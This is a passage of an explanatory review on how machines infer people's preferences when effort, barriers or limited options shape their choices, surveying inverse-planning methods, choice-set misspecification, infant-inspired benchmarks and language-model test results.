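| A choice arranged to be revealing | Choosing the environment that will rule out the most explanations | The experiment may be expensive or intrusive |
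| Asking the agent | Questions about wants, abilities and options | People may misremember or be polite |

Knowledge of effort doesn't have to be exact. With the barrier in place, the robot knows that the banana's utility is 3 lower than the apple's, so

R(banana) − R(apple) = C(banana) − C(apple) − 3

The apple costs 1, so the robot will correctly conclude that Ann prefers bananas if it estimates that her climb costs more than 4. But if it also used an estimate above 4 for Ben, whose climb costs only 2, it would wrongly conclude that he prefers bananas too. Any error in the cost produces an equal error in the reward, so a machine that assumes everyone climbs equally well will misjudge at least one of the two.

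A machine can estimate ability from tasks where it already knows what the person wants. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Milliken and Hollinger, who estimated people's skill at a driving task by assuming that drivers don't want to hit obstacles. The children who worked out whether Cookie Monster or Grover could climb reasoned similarly, since they knew what each puppet liked.

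Amin and Singh studied what a machine can learn by changing the environment. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a place x. It may or may not also value a place y. The experimenter then moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent goes to y. Steps have no cost in this model, but the agent values rewards less the longer it must wait for them, so distance works much like a cost. If each step reduces the value of a reward by a fifth, as in Amin and Singh's simulations, the choice shows that y is worth at least 21% as much as x (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21).

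They tested this approach on grids of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best method that used a single maze was wrong on its worst square by an average of more than 5, which is over half the highest reward. They report that an algorithm for choosing a series of revealing mazes identified the rewards effectively.

An experimenter with complete control could do better. Amin and Singh's method first offers the agent choices between places to find the best and the worst. It then offers a choice between each remaining place and a gamble on those two, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. With 100 places, about 21 experiments would be enough to estimate every reward to within 1% of the range, if each experiment showed what the agent would do from every place. The agent also has to choose optimally every time,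 which people don't. A robot can't rebuild Ann's kitchen, but it can still learn something by moving a banana, much as children placed a puppet's favourite treat on the tall box to find out whether he could climb.

The robot can also ask Ann, "Which would you like me to bring you?" Neither fruit would then cost her anything. It is harder to ask people which options they had in mind when they chose. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) describes this method as costly and subject to recall bias. Its alternative is to treat the options a person has chosen in the past as the ones they consider. For Ann, that list might contain only apples, so the robot would conclude nothing about bananas. That would avoid the original mistake, but the robot would also learn nothing from Ben, who could easily have taken a banana and didn't.

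### When the machine assumes the wrong options

A machine can represent costs correctly and still be wrong about what the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

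Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of error in four grid worlds, each with patches of lava and a goal. A simulated person chose the best route from a list, and a robot inferred the person's rewards using a different list. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than it would have earned with the correct list. Negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

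| Where the best route appeared | Robot's list compared with the person's | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists | Some routes missing | 0.04 |
| Both lists | Extra routes | −0.04 |
| Both lists | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| Robot's list only | Extra routes | 0.228 |
| Robot's list only | Some missing, some extra | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong list usually did no harm. The large average in the bottom row comes from a few very large regrets, the worst of them 24.7. With only 24 simulated cases and such extreme values, that average is very uncertain. Large regrets can occur when the person's choice is the worst route on the robot's list. For example, a person whose only routes are long and cross a lot of lava will choose the least bad one. If the robot's list wrongly includes much better routes, the robot will infer that the person likes long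 walks through lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large choice set, and check it with the person. A list that includes everything the person could have done will normally contain something worse than what they chose, so the robot is less likely to learn the exact opposite of the truth. But as Freedman and colleagues point out, this protection requires the person to have had at least two options. If the banana is completely out of reach, Ann has only the apple. A robot that thinks she could have had either fruit at equal cost, and begins with even odds on whether she is like Ann or Ben, will be 99% sure after one apple that she prefers apples, when the odds should have stayed even. Assuming a large choice set is therefore bad advice when a constraint leaves someone with no choice, and checking with the person is better.

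Economists have worked on this problem for decades, since they rarely know which products a shopper noticed or could afford. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) concludes that researchers need either stronger assumptions or richer data. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) assume only that everyone had at least some minimum number of options. If there are three fruits on the table and Ann could have taken at least two, then the one she took is not her least favourite. If she might have had only one option, her choice shows nothing about her preferences. This method usually gives a range of possible preferences instead of a single answer.

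Barseghyan and colleagues studied the deductibles that households choose for car insurance, the part of each claim that they pay themselves. A household that chooses a low deductible may dislike risk, or it may not have the savings to pay a large bill. They found that low risk aversion could explain the data, but that more than three-quarters of households must have been choosing from a limited set of deductibles. Earlier work that assumed every option was open had sometimes reported implausibly high risk aversion. A preference learner could easily make the same mistake and interpret a lack of savings as a dislike of risk.

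Richer data can narrow the range. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) uses repeated choices by the same households to estimate choice sets and preferences together. The method requires either a long record or a fairly small number of possible choice sets. Applying it to breakfast cereal purchases, Aguiar and Kashaev found that ignoring differences in choice sets can bias estimates of what people like.

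Wrong assumptions about how people choose can do similar damage. Schwarzer and colleagues review research on this problem, including a worst-case result by Hong and colleagues, who proved that in some settings a tiny error in the model of human behaviour can lead to an enormous error in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) acknowledges that the standard models are wrong in most applications, but cites experiments in which errors in the reward shrank as the model improved. So a machine may benefit from a better cost model, even an imperfect one.

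### Building costs in or learning them from data

A designer can write costs and rewards into a machine's model of people, or train a machine on many examples and hope that it learns the distinction. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) takes the second approach. The researchers trained a neural network on the behavior of simulated agents in small grid worlds to predict what each would do next, without building in an account of planning. They report that the network learned how agents balance costs and rewards. This approach is attractive because nobody has to list in advance everything that people find costly.

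In *AGENT*, Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) compared an extended version of this network with a model that had planning, objects and physics built in. Their animations were based on infant studies, including the 2017 experiments with walls, ramps and gaps. The network did reasonably well when the test scenes resembled its training, but had trouble with new physical layouts and new kinds of scene, which the other model handled better. This is good evidence that built-in costs help a machine generalise when the costs are physical, but weaker evidence about costs such as embarrassment or loss of money, which no physics simulator can calculate.

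Schwarzer and colleagues make the strongest case for learning from data. They train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a target, but the demonstrations showed only reaching towards the target, without picking anything up. A score of 1 means the object ended up at the target, and 0 means it got no closer. The method scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a robot trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the demonstrations scored zero or less.

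In principle, such a network could learn that people who leave a banana behind a high barrier often want it. But it would need training examples labelled with what the person wanted. Schwarzer and colleagues took the true rewards from a simulator, and describe estimating them in other settings as an open problem. Their guarantee also holds only if people behave the same way when the network is used as they did during training, so a network trained on good climbers could be wrong about what Ann wants.

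Even a perfectly trained network can't distinguish Ann from Ben using only their behavior with the barrier in place. At best, it can average their rewards. If half of the people who behave this way are like Ann and half are like Ben, the expected reward of a banana is (8 + 1) ÷ 2 = 4.5. This is more than the apple's 3, so a robot using the network should bring everyone bananas. If fewer than about 29% are like Ann, it should bring everyone apples. The network's answer therefore depends on how common each kind of person was in its training data. Observing a choice that Ann and Ben would make differently would still help more than any amount of such data.

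### Using language models to supply costs and constraints

Language models offer a compromise because they have learned from a great deal of writing about what people find difficult, expensive or embarrassing. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) use a language model to list possible preferences and estimate how likely each action would be under each one. A separate program then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.

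They tested the combined method on a version of the food truck problem. A diner walks past an open Chinese restaurant to see whether a Japanese one is open, finds it closed and goes back to the Chinese one. With GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, the combined method assigned a 48% probability to the correct ranking of Japanese, Chinese and Mexican food, out of 20 possible explanations. GPT-4o alone assigned it 1% when asked directly and 12% when asked to reason step by step. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner still turned back, the combined method assigned the same ranking only 0.3%, so it was not just ranking highest whichever food the diner walked towards.

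A second test is closer to Ann's situation. A simulated office worker called Alice likes Thai and Indian food, but in three of four scenes she eats something else because she is ill or has few options. In the fourth she eats Thai food. The combined method gave a probability of 37% to the two explanations that matched her tastes, compared with 5% when the language model answered directly. The direct answers put 62% on explanations in which Alice likes plain or comforting food. The language model treated constrained choices as preferences, and calculating the likelihood of each choice separately largely corrected this. This is only one case, though, and a current model might not make the same mistake.

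The method also depends on sensible estimates from the language model. Gelpí and colleagues warn that the model may suggest stereotyped explanations, and Bayes' rule can't correct for an explanation the model leaves out. If the model's estimates rest on the assumption that a girl who plays with the only toy in the room probably likes dolls, the program's answer will reflect that assumption.

A machine can also use language to record what it has inferred. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), models watch someone's behaviour, describe the person's preference in words and then plan from the description. After demonstrations of washing fruit before cutting it, a model that planned directly often left out the washing, but it was much more likely to include that step if it first wrote down the rule. The researchers tested household habits rather than costs, and report a success rate of only 52%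 for inferring preferences about sequences of actions. Still, a written note that "Ann likes bananas but finds the climb hard" would keep cost and reward separate in a form that Ann could read and correct.

In Alice's scenes, the researchers told the language model about her illness and the limited menus. A household robot would often have to discover such constraints. It could use general knowledge about people to guess that a climb might be hard, but that wouldn't show that the climb is hard for Ann. The most promising design therefore keeps separate estimates of cost and reward and uses a language model for its first guesses. It offers the person an easy choice or asks a question whenever it would act differently depending on whether cost or reward explains the person's behavior.

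## Is the human observer a good test for machine preference learners?

A robot that keeps separate estimates of how much Ann likes bananas and how hard she finds the climb could still be wrong about both. To check such machines, several research groups have given them the kinds of scene that psychologists show to infants, and counted a machine as successful if it rates as surprising the same events that people find surprising. This is a good test if people's judgments are right, or if the aim is to match people even when they are wrong.

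### Infant experiments rebuilt for machines

In AGENT, Shu and colleagues turned four kinds of infant experiment into 8,400 short animations. Each trial shows one or more videos of an agent, then a test video in which the same agent behaves either consistently or oddly. The machine scores how surprising the test video is. Its accuracy is the share of matched pairs in which the odd video scored higher, so guessing gives 50%.

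One group of trials tests whether a machine can infer a constraint hidden behind a screen, as 12-month-olds did when they saw a circle jump. When the screen drops, the consistent video shows an obstacle that explains the agent's detour. Some of the inconsistent videos show nothing there. Others show a wall that the agent could have passed more easily, because it is low or has a doorway. A machine that simply treats an empty space as surprising would fail the trials with these walls.

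Another group tests costs and rewards, using the design of the 2017 experiments with ten-month-olds. The agent accepts a harder obstacle to reach one object than to reach another. Both objects then appear together, and the agent should go to the one for which it accepted the harder obstacle.

Shu and colleagues also asked 300 adults to rate a sample of the test videos for surprise, with ten people rating each one. The average ratings were correct for every pair. Individual raters were right 87% of the time on costs and rewards, and 92% of the time on hidden constraints.

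### A network and a planner

The researchers tested two programs. The first, ToMnet-G, is a neural network based on the one in *Machine Theory of Mind*. It compresses the opening videos into a list of numbers that summarises the agent, combines this with the layout of the test scene, and predicts the agent's path. The further the actual path is from the prediction, the higher the surprise score. The network has no built-in costs or rewards, so it has to learn any equivalent from its training.

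BIPaCK, short for Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge, has both built in. It recreates the scene in a physics engine and tests many guesses about how rewarding each object is to the agent and how costly it is to use force. For each guess, a planner finds the path with the highest utility. The program gives more weight to guesses whose paths resemble the agent's actions in the opening videos, then uses the weighted guesses to predict the test path.

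The table shows each program's accuracy. In these tests, Shu and colleagues gave both programs the true positions of everything in the scene, so neither had to interpret the images.

| Trials | Training | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs and rewards | All types of trial | 89% | 95% |
| Costs and rewards | One type held out | 48% | 94% |
| Costs and rewards | No cost-reward trials | 75% | 92% |
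| Hidden constraints | All types of trial | 89% | 90% |
| Hidden constraints | One type held out | 69% | 86% |
| Hidden constraints | No hidden-constraint trials | 73% | 87% |

With full training, the network did slightly better than an individual human rater on cost-reward trials. When the researchers trained a new network on only one of the two types of cost-reward trial, it did no better than guessing on the other. Part of this drop may be because the new network had less to learn from. But if it had learned to weigh costs against rewards, it should have coped with the other type, since both require the same inference.

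The 75% in the third row is an average over two types of trial. In one, a harder obstacle stands in front of the object that the agent likes less, and the network got 95% of these trials right. In the other, both objects are equally easy to reach, and it got 55% right. A program can pass the first type by predicting that agents avoid hard obstacles, but to pass the second it has to work out from the opening videos which object the agent prefers. The network had apparently learned about obstacles, but not how to infer a preference from the effort an agent makes. Shu and colleagues found that it used a similar shortcut in some of the trials about goals.

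AGENT also has a gap, because its cost-reward tests never put the harder obstacle in front of the object the agent prefers. A program that assumed agents like whatever they work hardest for would pass both types of test, so a high score doesn't show that a machine subtracts costs from rewards. BIPaCK does subtract them, but we know this from its design rather than its score.

### A blocked goal in a grid world

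Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) designed the grid-world tasks in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, which can test both infants and machines. Stojnić and colleagues later gave the tasks to 11-month-olds. Each test has eight opening trials, and machines can first train on 28,000 simpler episodes. The episodes contain most of the elements of the tests, but a machine has to combine those elements in new ways to pass.

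In the inaccessible-goal task, an agent leaves its usual object for another, either while barriers surround the usual object or while both are within reach. A machine passes if its surprise score for the switch is higher when the usual object was within reach.

Three early neural networks scored 77%, 82% and 74% on this task, but 26%, 48% and 48% on a task that tests only whether a machine has learned which object the agent prefers. A network that hasn't learned this has no good basis for treating the switch as odd.

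A program could get similar scores with a much simpler rule, always predicting that the agent will go to the nearest object it can reach. When the usual goal is blocked, only one object is within reach, so the agent's move always matches the prediction. When both are within reach, the move contradicts the prediction about half the time, depending on which object is nearer. If the program guesses whenever its surprise scores for the two cases are equal, it will be right about 75% of the time without representing preferences at all. Stojnić and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for one of the networks, which predicted the next frame of the video. Even this rule may overstate what that network learned, because Gandhi and colleagues found that it often predicted that the agent would head for the blocked object.

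Researchers have since tried other approaches to BIB, including transformers, the type of network behind language models (*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, 2025). A Bayesian program had largely solved the benchmark by 2022. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues report in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) that it scored 99.7% on the inaccessible-goal task and at least 96% on each of the other four. Like BIPaCK, the program worked from the true state of the scene, although a version that interpreted 3D images did about as well.

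The program represents a preference as the probability that an agent will choose each object. If it starts with no information about an agent and then observes it choose a banana over an apple eight times, it might put the probability of another banana at 90%. When barriers surround the banana, the program removes it from the options and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. The apple's probability is now 100%, so the program predicts that the agent will switch to the apple. The switch doesn't change the program's estimate of what the agent prefers, because an agent with any other tastes would have done the same. If the banana had been within reach, the switch would have lowered the banana's probability from 90% to 82%.

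This is the correct way to treat an option that is impossible to get, but it doesn't help when the option is merely hard to get. In this program, the cost of moving affects which path the agent takes to its goal but not which goal it chooses. If Ann could climb the barrier but didn't think the banana was worth the climb, the program would treat her choice of the apple as evidence that she prefers apples. So a machine can get almost every blocked-goal trial right without weighing a cost against a reward.

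### Language models and the astronaut task

A more direct test uses Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' maps, from which adults judged how hard each terrain was for an astronaut to cross and how much each care package was worth. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023) gave this task to models that can interpret images, including GPT-4V and Claude 3. Each model's answers were only weakly related to people's.

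Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, repeated the test with newer models and a hybrid program called LIRAS. In LIRAS, a small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the instructions and writes a formal description of the world and the agent. It then reads the picture one grid square at a time. A separate program infers costs and rewards from the result by inverse planning. The table shows the correlation between each system's answers and people's average answers.

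| System | Rewards | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, answering from its own formal description | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| LIRAS | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The third row shows that the small model had trouble with more than interpreting the picture, because it couldn't draw the right conclusions even when it had the same kind of formal description that LIRAS used. o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, matched people about as well as LIRAS on costs but much less well on rewards. This is strange, because an observer who knows how hard the terrain is can use the astronaut's detours to put bounds on what the packages are worth. o3 may have estimated costs and rewards separately.

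o3 did better when the task was to work out which gem a player in a maze was heading for. In four of the five versions, it matched people about as well as LIRAS did. It did worse when the instructions said that a key could open more than one door. People then saw that a player who fetched a particular key could be heading for either of two gems, but in an example that Ying and colleagues describe, o3 still favoured one. In other words, it failed to take into account that a constraint had become looser.

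Broader tests can hide this kind of weakness. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See*, found that GPT-4o was nearly as good as people at identifying intentions in single images. They say they included cartoons like those in AGENT but report only an overall score, which doesn't show whether the model can weigh costs.

### Inferring preferences from described choices

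Language models did much better when researchers described the choices in words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, used the 47 choices from Jern and colleagues' experiment. They asked models to compare the choices two at a time and say which was stronger evidence that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 when it reasoned step by step and at 0.65 when it didn't. In a version where people chose between sets of electric shocks, the correlation with reasoning was 0.87.

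In this experiment, every option was open to the chooser, so the results don't show what a model would conclude from a constrained choice. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) came closer to testing this in *Mimicry Without Understanding*. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two imaginary currencies with equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. People could make this choice just because 12 is more than 11, so it shows only that a Tana isn't worth more than 12/11 of a Tenit to them. Similarly, seeing Ann take the easier fruit limits how much more she can like the other one but doesn't show which she prefers.

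The models then had to choose between a fixed amount in one currency and a lottery that paid out in either. Both models favoured the currency that people had supposedly chosen. This suggests that they took the choice as a sign of preference, but the prompt also said that people "tend to treat them differently", which hints that there is a preference to find. The researchers also measured only the models' own choices. A cleaner test would remove the hint and ask the models what people prefer.

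Newer models have overtaken all of the language models in these studies, so the low scores reflect what models could do in 2024 and 2025 and are not a good guide to the best models of late 2026. The tests still show which mistakes to look for. A model that passes the sweets test might fail the astronaut task, and a model that passes either one might misread a choice that a constraint explains.

### Reasons to use people as the standard

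People need very little evidence to infer someone's preferences. Infants in BIB see eight short videos before each test, while the networks trained on thousands. A household robot will have to learn about Ann from a few meals, so it should also be able to learn from little evidence. People can also apply what they learn to new situations. An adult who has seen someone refuse to climb a wall will have some idea of what that person will do at a ramp, and the held-out trials in AGENT test whether a machine does too.

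Comparing machines with people also helps show why a machine fails. A well-designed pair of videos distinguishes the sensible expectation from a specific shortcut, such as expecting the agent to return to the same place. If infants avoid the shortcut and a network doesn't, researchers know what the network is missing. The comparison is inexact because infants' looking time and a network's prediction error are different measures. Gandhi and colleagues scored each network by the frame it predicted worst, and report that alternatives such as averaging across frames gave lower scores.

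Shu and colleagues give two further reasons. First, human assumptions are a useful starting point for a machine because they narrow down the possible rewards and costs. Second, a machine that works with people has to predict what they will think, even if it could find a good reward function without human assumptions. For example, if Ann's family thinks she loves apples, a robot that brings her a banana may have to explain why, and it can explain better if it knows what they believe.

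This second reason supports building a machine that can predict human judgements, but not one that always adopts them. The robot could record that Ann's family thinks she prefers apples, and separately that she probably prefers bananas.

### When agreeing with people gives the wrong answer

Infants are a poor standard for the blocked-goal task. BIB's correct answer is the one its designers expected, but 11-month-olds looked about equally long at both outcomes. In Stojnić and colleagues' comparison across all six tasks, a hypothetical observer who was never surprised matched the infants better than any of the three networks did. Its typical error was 0.14, compared with 0.30 to 0.49 for the networks, because the infants showed only small differences in most tasks. A machine trained to match infants as closely as possible might end up with almost no expectations.

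BIB was right not to use the infants' answer as the standard for its blocked-goal task. If an agent has always gone for one object, its switch to another is easier to explain when the first is blocked, whatever infants make of it. But the standard is then an argument about what an observer should expect. The 99.7% score shows that a program's expectations match that argument, which doesn't establish that the program resembles an infant.

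Adults give clearer answers, but they also make mistakes, and a machine trained to agree with people would copy those mistakes. People can overlook a barrier that is always there, as children did in Amemiya and colleagues' experiments, and stories about effort can lead them to see a preference in a constrained choice. Averaging people's answers wouldn't help, because it removes individual slips but keeps any mistake that most people make.

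Even when people agree with a rational model, both can be wrong about what people do. Liu, Geng and colleagues also asked language models to predict how people would choose between thousands of pairs of gambles. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.94 with choosing the gamble that pays more on average. People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule, and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. GPT-4o interpreted choices much as people do, but it expected people to choose more rationally than they do. The researchers therefore suggest distinguishing alignment with human expectations from alignment with human behaviour.

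A test of agreement with human observers could also penalise improvement. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models a large set of experiments on economic biases. As the models became larger or more advanced, their answers became more human-like in preference tasks, but advanced large models often gave rational answers in belief tasks. Inferring what someone else wants is a belief task. If the same trend holds there, newer models may avoid some human mistakes and score lower as a result. This remains uncertain because Bini and colleagues studied models' own decisions, not their inferences about others.

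### Two other standards

Researchers could instead compare a machine with the answer that follows from Bayes' rule. Ying and colleagues scored their systems against people because, they say, this kind of reasoning has no "ground-truth" answer. The right estimate does depend on what the observer assumes about people's tastes and how they choose, and behaviour alone can't settle all of those assumptions. But a researcher can state them in the question, and in some cases they hardly matter. For instance, if Ann had to take something and could get only an apple, her choice reveals nothing about her tastes.

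Researchers can also simulate the chooser, so they know the true preferences. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) does this with an economic model in which people give extra weight to disappointing outcomes. The paper tests whether a language model that has seen someone's choices can recommend what is best for that person in new problems. The language model learned some kinds of preference reliably but persistently failed with others. Such a test can catch mistakes that human judges would also make, but only for people who choose in the way the simulation assumes.

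The other option is to remove the barrier and see what people choose. This tests the prediction a household robot most needs to get right. A machine could guess one person's choice by luck, so researchers would need to follow up many people and have it output probabilities.

Suppose half of the people who take the apple are like Ann and half are like Ben. When the banana is moved next to the apple, so that both are equally easy to reach, Ann will take the banana 99% of the time and Ben 12% of the time. The best prediction for someone who could be either is therefore a 56% chance of taking the banana. Researchers can score a prediction by squaring the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a banana, 0 for an apple). Lower scores are better.

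| Machine's assumption | Predicted chance of taking the banana | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer what they took | 5% | 0.50 |
| Either explanation could be true | 56% | 0.25 |
| People prefer what they skipped | 95% | 0.40 |

If most human judges think that these people prefer apples, the first machine will match the judges' answers best but make the worst predictions. If the researchers followed up only Ann, the third machine would usually look best, even though it assumes that everyone wants what they skipped.

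Follow-up choices have problems too. Someone who has eaten apples for a year may have come to like them, so a choice made today may not show what that person wanted a year ago. Some barriers, such as poverty or illness, are also hard to remove for a test.

### Test items that separate the three standards

To find out which of the three standards a machine meets, researchers need questions that have a different answer under each. Suppose an observer knows that 70% of the people in a building take a banana when a banana and an apple are both on the table. The observer then sees a resident take an apple in one of three scenes and estimates the chance that this person will take a banana in the follow-up.

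| Scene | Answer calculated from the facts given | What human judges may think | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bananas are locked away, and the resident has to take something | 70% | Children often infer a liking for apples | Unlock the bananas and put both fruits on the table |
| The bananas are on a high shelf, and the resident doesn't fetch the ladder | 65% | Adults who have heard about people who did fetch it may infer a liking for apples | Put both fruits on the table |
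| Both fruits are on a tray, with the apple first | Close to 0% | The resident likes apples | Put the banana first |

In the first scene, the choice reveals nothing, so the answer stays at 70%. The second requires one more fact, such as that 20% of residents who would take a banana from the table also fetch the ladder, and that nobody else does. The answer is then

0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3) = 65%

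Stating this figure matters because stories about people who fetched the ladder could otherwise give observers a good reason to expect more effort. With the figure fixed, an observer who changes their answer after hearing the stories is making a mistake.

In the third scene, the calculation is based on the assumption that everyone takes their favourite fruit, which most human judges would probably share. But suppose half of the residents take whatever comes first. Then someone who takes the apple when it comes first has a 77% chance of being one of these residents, who would also take the banana if it came first. The follow-up would show that both the judges and the calculation were wrong, and that the calculation needs a better model of how people choose.

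Each scene should also have a version without the constraint or with the tray reversed, so that a machine can't pass by giving the same answer every time. The researchers should ask for an estimate before and after the observer sees the choice. In the locked scene, any change in the estimate is a mistake, even if the researchers and the machine start with different estimates of how many people like bananas.

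The locked scene could separate all three standards if the bananas had been out of reach for a year. Human judges might put the chance of a resident choosing a banana at 30%, while the calculation still gives 70%. If 55% of residents took a banana once the cupboard was open, some had probably got used to apples. A robot deciding what to buy this week should use the 55% figure. If it also has to explain its shopping to someone who has watched the residents eat apples all year, it will need the human judges' 30% estimate as well.
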